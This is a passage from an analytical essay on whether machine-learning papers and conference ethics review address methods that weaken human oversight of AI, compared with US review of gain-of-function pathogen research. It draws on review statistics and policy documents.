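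This forecast is as detailed as grade 3 requires, but it concerns performance instead of oversight. It identifies the mechanism, the conditions and the result, and he could make it without knowing who would use the method. A researcher with these skills could also work out what happens when a wrong answer keeps winning a model's majority vote. Researchers probably forecast performance and not oversight because reviewers expect an analysis of when a method stops performing well, while no conference asks which outside check the method makes unnecessary.

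Authors can describe the lost check without guessing whether oversight will decline across the industry. If they are unsure how widely a method will be adopted, they should still mention the risk, using "could" instead of "will".

### Was the knowledge at hand?

Some authors cited work that could have alerted them to the risk. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, whose impact statement is the ready-made text, cites *Constitutional AI* and a survey of the opportunities and risks of large general-purpose models. Yuan and colleagues cite *Constitutional AI* and also describe its method in their discussion of related work. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues include a paragraph on how a weaker teacher can supervise a stronger learner, which is one of the central problems in oversight research.

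However, a citation is weak evidence of what someone has read. The warning in *Constitutional AI* is two sentences long and comes near the end of the main text. A researcher looking for the training procedure would have no reason to read that far, and could cite the paper correctly without seeing the warning.

The growth of safety research is a broader measure of how much authors could have drawn on. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract, and labeled nine of the 2019 papers (0.3%) and 999 of the 2026 papers (8.3%) as AI safety research. Authors writing the first compulsory statements in 2020 could have attended these conferences for years and hardly encountered the subject.

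Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organization or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, or about 16%. The 2026 figure probably misses some links, but most of the growth in safety research evidently came from researchers outside the specialist groups. A capability researcher in 2026 was therefore much more likely than one in 2019 to have a colleague who worked on safety.

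Few of these safety papers were about oversight, though. The largest group, 657 of the 2,328 over the whole period, was on interpretability. Another 584 were on attacks and ways of provoking bad behavior, and 457 were on training models to behave as people want. Only 164 were on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI on tasks they find hard to judge. With 53 more on monitoring and nine on controlling models that might resist, the total is 226, or about four in every thousand accepted papers. An author could have seen plenty of safety research without coming across the question of what happens when a method removes an outside check.

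These figures are approximate because the boundary between safety and neighboring subjects such as truthfulness is vague, and a title and abstract may not show what a paper is mainly about. The count also leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much of the research on oversight appears. Authors who followed those sources could have found this research more easily than the conference figures suggest.

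On this evidence, ignorance of the risk is a reasonable explanation for why papers from 2020 didn't mention oversight, but a less convincing one for papers from 2026. The grades don't rise steadily with the date. The earliest of the ten papers scores 3, and all six papers from 2025 and 2026 other than *Absolute Zero* and the looped-model study score 0 or 1. Ten papers are too few to establish a trend, and three of those six describe methods that keep their outside check. But ignorance isn't the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues were able to list the risks they left undiscussed.

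## Does ethics review catch what authors miss, and does it change the research?

An ethics review can raise risks that authors leave out of their paper. But a paper usually gets one only if an ordinary reviewer or area chair flags it, and ethics reviewers have little power over what the authors do next.

### How a flag works

The 2026 NeurIPS review form has eight boxes for major concerns that need an expert, on subjects such as privacy, research on human subjects, and "safety and security". Reviewers are supposed to tick one only for concerns that "would constitute rejection if they are substantiated". If authors merely fail to discuss a method's dual-use implications, meaning how a useful method could also do serious harm, NeurIPS tells reviewers to raise this with the area chair instead. Ethics reviewers therefore don't normally deal with gaps in impact statements.

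NeurIPS scheduled most ethics reviews for July 6 to 20, 2026, and asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers. According to NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines*, their job is to "validate or disprove" the ordinary reviewer's concern. They may also raise their own concerns. The authors can reply, and the program committee treats the ethics reviewers' comments as advice when deciding whether to accept the paper.

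At ICLR, every reviewer must say whether a paper might violate the conference's Code of Ethics and, if so, why. The area chair then resolves flagged cases with the program chairs and an ethics board. Papers for ICLR 2026 were due on September 24, 2025, and reviewers could report concerns until November 26, at least two months after most authors had finished their experiments.

### What ethics reviewers asked for

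Besides impact statements, Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2021. About a fifth of the reviews dealt with policy, such as whether a board had approved experiments on people or animals. Most of the others raised questions that needed more judgment, about bias, privacy, surveillance, the environment or datasets with a dubious history.

In 51% of the reviews, ethics reviewers asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 27% they asked them to do something about mitigating it. They recommended adding material in 64 reviews and removing it in only six. Even a request about mitigation could be modest, as when one reviewer said that a paper on a new privacy attack would ideally include a defense, but that a fuller discussion of possible defenses would be enough.

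Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and always agreed to at least some of the suggestions. In one case, they agreed to replace an image dataset that its creators had withdrawn, explaining that they had used it only because an earlier paper had. But the conference did not check whether authors kept such promises unless it had made acceptance conditional on them.

In 14 of the reviews (15%), the ethics reviewer said that the problem affected a whole subfield. Some used this to excuse the paper. One accepted that people could misuse a method for generating images, but wrote that this was not unique to the method and did not "preclude acceptance". Others wanted more from the authors anyway. One paper presented a model that needed a lot of data. Its authors replied that every other approach did too, and the reviewer called this a first step that did not address the core issues.

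ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of language research. This makes a rule of the excuse authors give when they appeal to the norms of their subfield. The rule protects authors from being blamed for common practice, but, like the excuse, it misses losses of oversight that build up across papers. Once enough papers have let a model grade its own answers, the next paper to do so falls within the norms.

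The guidelines also include examples of poor ethics reviews. In one, a model that is 60% accurate is already used in schools in the authors' country, and the reviewer tells them to withdraw it or "insist on a human in the loop at all times". ACL Rolling Review responds that the model may be useful even at that accuracy, and that a human in the loop is only one possible remedy. That is fair, but a reviewer looking for advice on human oversight would find it mentioned mainly as an example of what not to demand.

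At least one ethics reviewer in 2021 thought a paper on a general method should have discussed possible applications and their effects on society, even though the reviewer described the paper as a very "upstream" contribution, far from any application. ICML's later scope clause would make it easier for authors to resist such a request.

The 50 papers are not a typical sample because they include every accepted paper that had an ethics review, but only the rejected papers whose authors made their reviews public. Another 215 rejected papers had ethics reviews that Liu and colleagues could not see, and some of the most serious problems may have been in those papers.

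### Do reviewers flag the right papers?

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and colleagues, draws on the conference organizers' access to all the reviews. It reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions for ethics review, and that in 97% of those cases only one reviewer did so.

NeurIPS also sent each of 882 papers to two independent committees that year to test how consistent its decisions were. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. If reviewers had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been less than one paper, so the reviewers were responding to something in the papers. Still, when one committee flagged a paper, the other did so only about 13% of the time.

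Ethics reviewers often disagreed too. Judging by figures from Bengio and colleagues, among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw an ethical issue in 39%, neither did in 35%, and only one did in 26%. Some ordinary reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked how the authors presented their results.

*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), written by that year's chairs, reports 419 flagged papers in the main track. Reviewers had not specified the kind of issue for 115 of them. The chairs checked these by hand and found no apparent issue in 103. Ethics review in computer security also depends on ordinary reviewers, according to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), and the people interviewed for that study agreed that reviewers should have to explain their ethics ratings in words.

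Papers that reviewers should have flagged but didn't are harder to count. In 2021 and 2022, the chairs found some by searching for keywords on subjects such as surveillance and facial recognition, and in 2021 they also searched for the names of withdrawn datasets. This works for harms the chairs already know about. They could also have searched for phrases such as "without human labels", but there is no sign that they did.

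Few ethics reviews affected acceptance. In 2021, NeurIPS accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made specific changes, and all eight eventually appeared. It rejected one paper from the main track on ethical grounds, because the authors could not have made the necessary changes in time.

The numbers at ICLR in 2023 were similarly small. The program chairs went through 190 flagged papers, the ethics committee discussed at least 20 in detail, and five received conditional acceptances. To save effort, ICLR gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. The chairs also handled papers on models and methods with possible ethical biases themselves if there was "no deployment and no immediate harm". A paper on a new training method usually involves neither, so it might never have reached the ethics committee.

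### More flags, and more papers

The best evidence on what happens after a flag comes from Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*. They chose ICLR because it publishes the reviews of all its submissions, including rejected ones. They collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. (Their data for 2021 contained no public flags.)

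Much of this rise comes from the growth of ICLR, which had 3,422 submissions in 2022 (Paper Copilot, *ICLR statistics*) and 19,525 in 2026 (ICLR, 2026). The table compares these figures with those for NeurIPS. The NeurIPS rows for 2022 and 2023 come from NeurIPS (2023) and include papers on datasets, which reviewers flag more often.

| Conference | Submissions | Flagged papers | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
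| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% |
| ICLR 2022 | 3,422 | 107 | 3.1% |
| ICLR 2023 | 4,955 | 190 | 3.8% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 1,100 | 5.6% |

The number of flagged papers at ICLR increased about tenfold from 2022 to 2026, while submissions increased almost sixfold. At the 2022 rate, reviewers would have flagged about 610 papers in 2026, so growth in submissions accounts for roughly half of the papers flagged that year.

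The rate may have risen because reviewers became more attentive to harm, but they also had new kinds of misconduct to report. For 2026, ICLR treated undisclosed use of language models as a violation of its Code of Ethics, and it rejected papers that cited nonexistent references. Some of the 1,100 flags may be about misconduct of this kind. A falling rate is also hard to interpret. The NeurIPS chairs saw the drop in 2023 as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but reviewers might have been flagging less carefully.

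### What happened to 446 resubmissions

Of the 2,498 flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues wanted to know what their authors did next, when the original reviewers no longer had influence. They searched a large index of publications for later versions, using titles, authors' names and key terms, and found 6,618 candidates. They narrowed these to 601 likely matches, read each pair of papers, and kept 446.

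For each pair, they found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They distinguished changes to procedures, such as consent, study oversight or data access, from changes to methods, such as the data, models, evaluations or experimental design.

| What changed | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
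| Mainly the wording, such as claims, limitations or discussion of harms | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

In 370 cases (83%), the authors either did nothing about the concern or changed only how they wrote about it. In the other 76, they took steps such as removing information that identified people, obtaining approval from an ethics board, or adding a safety evaluation. Four researchers coded the cases and met regularly to keep their judgments consistent, but they don't report how often they agreed.

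### Why authors changed so little

Comparing two versions cannot show why authors changed something, so Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 cases. They invited an author of each for an interview, and three accepted.

In the review histories, authors often answered ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions, but left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers raised the concern, while the rest discussed technical matters. In at least one case, the reviewer who emphasized ethics gave the paper a 6, and the reviewers who didn't flag ethics gave it a 4 or 5. Authors who wanted a higher score had more reason to satisfy the technical reviewers.

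All three interviewees described peer review as affecting how a paper looks more than what researchers study. The first said that revisions mostly meant adding tables and metrics. The second accepted several of the concerns as "fair points" but called review "really about an editorial process", although their team went well beyond editing: they cut the disputed part, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation. The third rewrote the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip".

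Three people cannot represent everyone who wrote the thousands of flagged papers, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually frustrated. But their accounts fit the incentives, because a rejected author will probably get new reviewers at the next conference. Figures from NeurIPS 2021 suggest that those reviewers would usually not flag the same paper.

### How much does the 83% show?

Some ethics flags are mistaken, and the right response to those is to change nothing, so the 83% figure does not show that authors ignored that share of reasonable requests. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers judged the flags unfounded for about a third of papers. If the same share of flags at ICLR were unfounded, and none of these led to real changes, authors would have changed the research in about 26% of the remaining cases, which is still a minority.

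In other cases, reviewers may have wanted only new wording. In half the ethics reviews that Liu and colleagues read, reviewers asked authors to identify or discuss a problem. They mentioned mitigation in only about a quarter. An author who did as asked could therefore be in the "mainly the wording" group.

Other limits of the study could make ethics review look weaker or stronger than it is. Nishi and colleagues point out that they could not see projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, which might be the review's strongest effect. They traced only 24% of the rejected and withdrawn papers, and the rest may include such projects. They also left out flagged papers that ICLR accepted, where the organizers could still require changes. On the other hand, some of the 76 teams that changed their research would probably have done so anyway, and the study had no comparison group of unflagged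 papers to show how often that happens. All the papers came from ICLR, though the researchers expect the same pattern at conferences with a similar review process.

A change of wording can be useful for oversight risks. If a reviewer persuaded researchers to explain how mistakes in their self-grading method could go unnoticed, their paper might rise from 0 to 3 on the 0-to-4 scale. Nishi and colleagues would still code this change as rhetorical, because the method would be the same. It would probably count as a change to the research only if the paper reached 4 by adding a test. Nishi and colleagues did not grade the new wording, so we cannot tell how many of the 153 papers coded as rhetorical gave readers a better forecast of any harm.

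### Has anyone flagged an oversight risk?

No published account of ethics review describes a flag about a training method that weakens human oversight. Bengio and colleagues list fake content, surveillance, undisclosed security flaws and poor treatment of paid annotators among the most common problems of 2021. In the main track of NeurIPS 2023, reviewers flagged discrimination, bias or fairness in 122 papers and privacy or security in 91. The 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues examined most closely were about fairness, research practice, harmful applications, and privacy, security or safety. CSPaper's *ICLR 2025 Townhall*, a forum report on a meeting at the conference, ranks the legality of data first, with 38 cases.

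This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the researchers and chairs grouped concerns under broad headings, and those they labeled "safety" could include oversight risks. The reviews of the flagged ICLR papers are public, but nobody appears to have searched them for oversight risks.

The ethics review categories make a flag about oversight unlikely. The closest category at NeurIPS is "safety and security", and the 2024 guidelines give autonomous weapons, misinformation and deepfakes as examples. A reviewer would probably find it easier to raise a concern about oversight at ICML, which has a box marked "Other" and asks reviewers to explain their concerns in detail.

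Even then, the flag might not reach anyone who knew the subject. In 2021, NeurIPS assigned ethics reviewers by matching the concern to one of seven areas of expertise, none of which was about supervising AI systems. Of the 105 people it recruited, 92 had expertise in discrimination, bias or fairness. An ordinary reviewer who works on training methods might be better able to judge which check a new method removes. NeurIPS encourages reviewers, under "Limitations", to consider whether authors have missed any critical points. A reviewer can raise a problem there without flagging the paper, but has to think of it unprompted, and the four reviewers of GPT-3 did not.

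### Carrying flags forward and reviewing earlier

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a paper should have to disclose any earlier ethics flag in confidence, naming its category and saying whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then look at the issue without telling the ordinary reviewers where the paper had been submitted or how it had scored. This would fit the existing rules fairly well. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to seek out earlier reviews of a resubmitted paper, because doing so could reveal who the authors are, and under the proposal reviewers wouldn't need to.

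Disclosure would give authors a reason to keep their promises after a rejection. It would be harder to enforce for papers rejected from NeurIPS or ICML, because those reviews are private unless the authors publish them. It would also pass on mistaken flags along with good ones, and it would not address risks that no reviewer had flagged, which seems to be the usual case.

The second proposal would require authors to complete an ethics review before submitting a full paper. Reviewers could then comment on the data and experimental design while authors could still change them. This suits oversight risks better, because adding a human check to a training method is much easier before the experiments than after. Nishi and colleagues also want conferences to match reviewers to papers more closely by field, since authors tend to dismiss criticism from people they think have misunderstood the work.

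All of this would require more ethics reviewers. If reviewers at ICML 2026 had flagged papers at ICLR's rate, the 56 ethics reviewers whom Kim, Deng and colleagues counted would have had almost 1,400 papers to read, or about 25 each. NeurIPS asks its ethics reviewers to take no more than five. A conference would have to recruit far more of them to review every submission early. Otherwise, it would have to decide in advance which projects needed an early review.

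## How is gain-of-function research reviewed, and how well has that worked?

In the United States, officials review some experiments on pathogens before agreeing to fund them. Most of the controversy has been about gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a biological agent new or stronger properties. Much of this work poses little danger, but some experiments make a pathogen deadlier or help it spread. Researchers do these experiments to learn which natural changes would be most dangerous and to prepare for a pandemic, but critics fear that a laboratory accident could start one.

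### From two bird flu papers to an executive order

In 2011, scientists announced that they had made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. A federal advisory board recommended that journals publish the two papers on the work with some details removed. That compromise proved unworkable, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), and in 2012 the board had to choose between full publication and none. It favored publication, and both papers appeared that year. The altered virus already existed, so the board could at most have limited who learned how to make it.

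The dispute led to the first US policy on dual-use research, meaning research whose results could also do serious harm. On March 29, 2012, the government told its agencies to review all the studies they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, Akst reported in *Risky Research Review*. The bird flu researchers had voluntarily halted their work. They resumed in January 2013, a month before the government published further rules, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

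Two laboratory mistakes in 2014 renewed the concern. Government staff sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they thought they had killed, and researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. That fall, the government paused funding for experiments it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The pause affected 21 projects, according to *Public Health Preparedness*, a 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

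The pause ended in 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a review framework. Its agencies had to refer a proposal to a departmental group if they "reasonably anticipated" that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a pathogen that scientists had made more transmissible or virulent and that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. The group weighed the risks against the benefits and asked whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. It then advised the agency, which did not have to follow the advice.

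In May 2024, the White House announced a replacement that combined this framework with the dual-use rules. It covered more experiments than before, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the New York Times that he gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the research under review.

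The 2024 policy never took effect. Universities had prepared for it to start on May 6, 2025, but on May 5, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). The order also called for a halt to federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Officials took almost 15 months to publish a new policy.

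### What the 2026 policy prohibits

*Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), released on July 28, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Under the 2017 framework, agencies could fund the riskiest experiments after a review.

Research falls under the ban if it meets both parts of a test. The first part is that scientists seek or achieve one of seven outcomes with a biological agent, or run a "substantial risk" of achieving one. In these outcomes, the agent:

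1. becomes more harmful (creating a mirror organism, a microbe built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, counts here)
2. disrupts a protective immune response, or makes a vaccine against it less effective
3. resists a useful drug or other treatment, or evades detection
4. becomes more stable or spreads more easily
5. infects different species or tissues
6. has an easier target, because people, animals or plants have become more susceptible to it
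7. exists again after eradication or extinction

The second part is that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The document defines this as a substantially negative effect on an area such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. One example is a rise in hospital admissions large enough to impair the health system. Smaller effects in several areas can also add up to a significant one. The harm can also come from an "information hazard", which is knowledge that is itself dangerous, so instructions for making a pathogen could count as well as the pathogen.

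Both parts matter because many ordinary experiments meet the first. A scientist who makes a skin bacterium resistant to one of the many antibiotics that kill it produces the third outcome but probably does not put society at risk.

The definition of a biological agent covers any microorganism or infectious material that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment. Officials describe this broad definition as a shift from lists of agents to a risk-based approach. A list is easier to apply, but it cannot include a pathogen that nobody has discovered or made yet.

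A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and in significant harm to society. Agencies may fund this research only after independent review. Whether a project can be funded may therefore depend on whether its risk is "substantial" or merely potential, but "substantial" is not defined. The lower limit is clearer. An experiment "has the potential" for an outcome if experts in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

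Scientists whose research is potentially dangerous must write a risk mitigation plan, which the definitions say is "not a plan on how to allow for" dangerous or potentially dangerous research. Taken literally, this conflicts with the rule that agencies may fund potentially dangerous research after a review. Most likely, scientists are meant to redesign the experiment until the dangerous outcome is no longer a realistic possibility. Reviewers would then mainly check the new design, but they also receive an assessment of risks and benefits, and the policy does not explain how much benefit could justify a risk that remains.

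### From attestation to decision

The review has five main steps:

1. Before applying for federal money, the scientist who leads a project decides whether it meets either definition. She signs an attestation, a written declaration of her answer.
2. If the project might meet one, she and a review body at her institution analyze its risks and benefits. The body must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. Another official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.
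3. The funding agency reads the attestations for all the proposals it is considering and looks for risky projects that scientists have missed. If a project is potentially dangerous, the agency asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a mitigation plan.
4. A single independent third-party body, which serves the whole government, reviews these documents and makes a recommendation. It should take no more than 90 days where practicable, or 30 days in an emergency or a case critical to national security.
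5. The agency decides whether to fund the project. If it does, the institution checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

Scientists also have to keep evaluating their work after it starts. If a project might now meet the definition of dangerous research, the lead scientist must stop work immediately and notify her institution and the agency within 24 hours. This rule applies to every federally funded project, including those that the independent body never reviewed.

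Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The government may also treat a scientist's violation as her employer's. Even a scientist who has not lied can incur these penalties for "failure to recognize and report" a dangerous result that she did not anticipate.

The ban applies only to federal funding, and purely computational research is mostly exempt. Universities that take federal money must also look for dangerous projects in their privately funded research and report them each year. The government encourages institutions that receive no federal money to set up similar procedures, and warns that failing to do so could affect their chances of getting federal funding later.

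### How many false attestations would an audit catch?

The process begins with scientists judging whether their own projects are dangerous, so it needs a way to catch those who wrongly say no. The independent body may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year.

Suppose a scientist files one false attestation a year for four years, and auditors check the full 25% and recognize every false one they see. Each false attestation has a 75% chance of escaping the audit. The chance that all four escape is 0.75⁴, or about 32%, so the auditors have about a 68% chance of catching at least one.

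This is an upper bound on what the audit can achieve, because the body "may" audit up to 25% of attestations but doesn't have to audit any. Auditors will also miss some false attestations, because they have to judge what an experiment is likely to produce. If they check a share *a* of attestations and recognize a share *d* of the false ones they check, the probability of catching at least one of four false attestations is 1 − (1 − *ad*)⁴. The table shows how quickly this probability falls as *a* and *d* decrease.

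| Share audited each year | Auditors recognize every false attestation | Auditors recognize half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 68% | 41% |
| 10% | 34% | 19% |
| 5% | 19% | 10% |

Audits have at most a 25% chance of catching a scientist who files only one false attestation. Given the penalties, that might still deter someone who knows she is lying. It does much less to prevent honest mistakes, because a scientist who has overlooked a danger sees no reason to fear an audit, and her proposal may not contain the details that would reveal the danger to anyone else.

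However, the audit is a backup to the funding agency, which is supposed to examine every attestation for the proposals it is considering. The overall chance of catching a false attestation could therefore be higher than the table suggests, depending on how well agencies recognize risky proposals.

### What is not yet in force

Nobody can yet measure how well review works under the new policy, because most of the policy is not yet in operation. In its notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026), the main US funder of medical research, says agencies have 90 days to set up the independent body and 120 days to publish detailed guidance. Institutions have 180 days to create their own review bodies.

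Counted from the policy's release, the first two deadlines were October 26 and November 25, 2026. By early December there was no public sign of the independent body or of NIH's guidance. The deadline for institutions is in January 2027. The projects that NIH paused under the 2025 order remain paused until the guidance and the review process are in place. The evidence on how well such review works therefore comes from the earlier rules.

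### Four projects in eight years

Few proposals reached the departmental group that HHS set up in 2017. GAO reported in 2023 that the group had reviewed three by September 2022, all on influenza and all from the same NIH institute. Two were older projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted.

By July 2025, the number of projects that had reached the group had risen to four, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Researchers changed or removed parts of three projects to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. At ICLR, authors changed the research itself in only 17% of the resubmissions that Nishi and colleagues traced. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the biologists had a stronger reason to respond, since HHS could withhold funding for the experiments.

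The small number of referrals is harder to interpret. NIH told GAO that it supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on the agents and toxins covered by the dual-use rules. Most of them may have had nothing to do with making a pathogen more dangerous, so the figures don't show that officials failed to refer any they should have. Some scientists may also have avoided proposing experiments that would need a long review, and the number of referrals doesn't measure that effect of the framework.

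GAO nevertheless found good reasons to doubt that agencies had referred everything they should have. The departmental group could review only what an agency sent it, and HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that the phrase could mean either that a dangerous pathogen was more likely than not to result or that it was certain to result. NIH officials considered the criteria clear, but the NIH institute that made all the referrals had written its own guidance advising staff to err on the side of inclusion.

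The auditors also couldn't tell whether the group had the right expertise, because HHS kept its membership secret. Officials said staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research. This is a serious reason to withhold names, but GAO pointed out that HHS could still describe the reviewers' qualifications and how they applied their criteria. As of December 2025, HHS had not carried out the recommendations on either problem.

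In a second audit, the department's inspector general also concluded that NIH needed to improve its oversight of this research (Fera, 2023, *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research*). In testimony to a Senate committee, Wolinetz (2024) defended the American rules as imperfect but "arguably" the most rigorous in the world for pathogen research. She may well be right, but even the most rigorous rules in the world can overlook dangerous projects.

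### Research that slipped through

The best-known disputed case concerns the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Britschgi (2025) reports in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that NIH continued to fund experiments there on SARS-like coronaviruses during the 2014 pause, and that the HHS group never reviewed them after 2017. He considers this a clear failure, but people disagree about whether the experiments met the official definitions. That disagreement suggests that the definitions were too vague.

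The case attracts attention because some people believe that research in Wuhan caused the COVID-19 pandemic. US intelligence agencies disagree. The CIA and the Department of Energy favor a laboratory leak with low confidence, while the National Intelligence Council and four other bodies favored a natural origin in a 2021 assessment (Zimmer and Anthes, 2025). GAO found no studies in the literature it reviewed that identified an outbreak definitely caused by gain-of-function research of concern. But the weakness in the review process doesn't depend on how the pandemic began, because an experiment can deserve review whether or not it later causes harm.

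In 2022, researchers at Boston University altered a coronavirus without first clearing the experiment with the government. The altered strain was less lethal than the original virus, which was reassuring, but nobody could have relied on that result when deciding whether the experiment needed a review. The Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) reports that some scientists criticized the lack of prior review, while others raised the wider problem that research without government funding does not have to follow the government's rules.

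Officials had another chance to identify dangerous projects in 2025, when NIH suspended funding for 40 projects under the executive order. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, according to a Science article translated in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Others studied the antibodies people produce against deadly viruses, without using the viruses directly.

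Britschgi reports that the list included almost no research on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent critic of gain-of-function research, told him that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses should have been on it. Ebright accuses NIH's virology staff of deliberately leaving them off. Confusion over a new and broad definition might also explain some of the omissions, but it doesn't readily explain why officials would include tuberculosis and leave out bird flu. If Ebright is right about the missing projects, the list omitted research that belonged on it, in addition to including projects that didn't.

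In each of these cases, critics objected to how someone had decided which projects the rules covered, not to expert reviewers wrongly approving a dangerous proposal. The departmental group could do little about projects that nobody sent to it, because it had no power to request them itself.

### Is the new policy too strict?

Many microbiologists criticize the new U.S. rules on risky pathogen research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) says that the definitions are broad, the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is unclear, and the penalties are high. It expects the rules to shut down research that the country needs for future outbreaks. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the rules are meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed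 Reviews*).

How much society would lose from a ban depends on what the research has achieved. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said gain-of-function research of concern had advanced scientific knowledge. The bird flu experiments of 2012, for example, identified mutations that might let the virus spread through the air between people, so scientists know what to look for in outbreaks among animals. But the experts split four to four on whether such research had helped produce vaccines or treatments. One skeptic argued that developers make these in response to natural threats, and nobody knows whether a strain made in a laboratory will ever appear in nature.

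The government replies that it does not intend to impede basic or applied research. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from the HHS agency responsible for preparedness, adds that scientists may still develop essential medical products and defenses against bioterrorism. The requirement of significant harm to society should also protect most routine work. But the tuberculosis suspensions show how officials can apply a broad definition in practice, and a scientist planning several years of work cannot rely on the government's stated intentions.

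The definition HHS used in 2017 covered only pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and there is a case for broadening it. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* points out that COVID-19 killed fewer than 1% of the people it infected but still caused deaths and economic damage around the world. A laboratory that made a similar virus more transmissible might have argued that its work fell outside the 2017 definition.

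Gronvall also objects that scientists cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, and that this is often why they run it. The policy partly allows for this. Scientists have to report only what experts would consider reasonably likely, and if an experiment unexpectedly produces a dangerous result, they must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. But the penalties undermine this allowance, because a careful scientist who fails to recognize a dangerous result faces the same maximum penalty as a dishonest one, a five-year exclusion from funding. The government could remove much of the objection by reserving that exclusion for people who knowingly conceal a danger or recklessly ignore it.

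Some critics would prefer to make the research safer. In *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. Better laboratories would reduce accidents, but they would not stop someone from using a published method to make a weapon, the other main danger that GAO's sources describe.

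In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infection control consultant Brenna Doran asks what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. GAO's findings suggest an answer, since nobody outside the funding agencies had been checking which proposals those agencies failed to refer. The new body can do some of this checking through random audits, which the 2017 group could not do.

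### Is it too weak?

Other critics have wanted stronger and more independent control for years. Under both the 2017 framework and the abandoned 2024 policy, the agencies that fund the research also decided which projects needed a special review. 虎嗅网 reports that NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, says the agencies can no longer grade their own homework under the new policy. This is only partly true. Scientists still make the first judgment about their own projects, and agencies still look for the ones that scientists miss. The agencies also set up the independent body, whose members can include government officials, and make the final funding decision.

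The new body is nevertheless more open than the old group. It must disclose its members' names and report its recommendations to the public each year, though it can withhold details that might endanger security or reveal confidential business information. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who briefly advised NIH on drafts of the policy in 2025, told Britschgi that officials had argued over how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. Under the published version, agencies can request a faster review on those grounds but cannot skip it.

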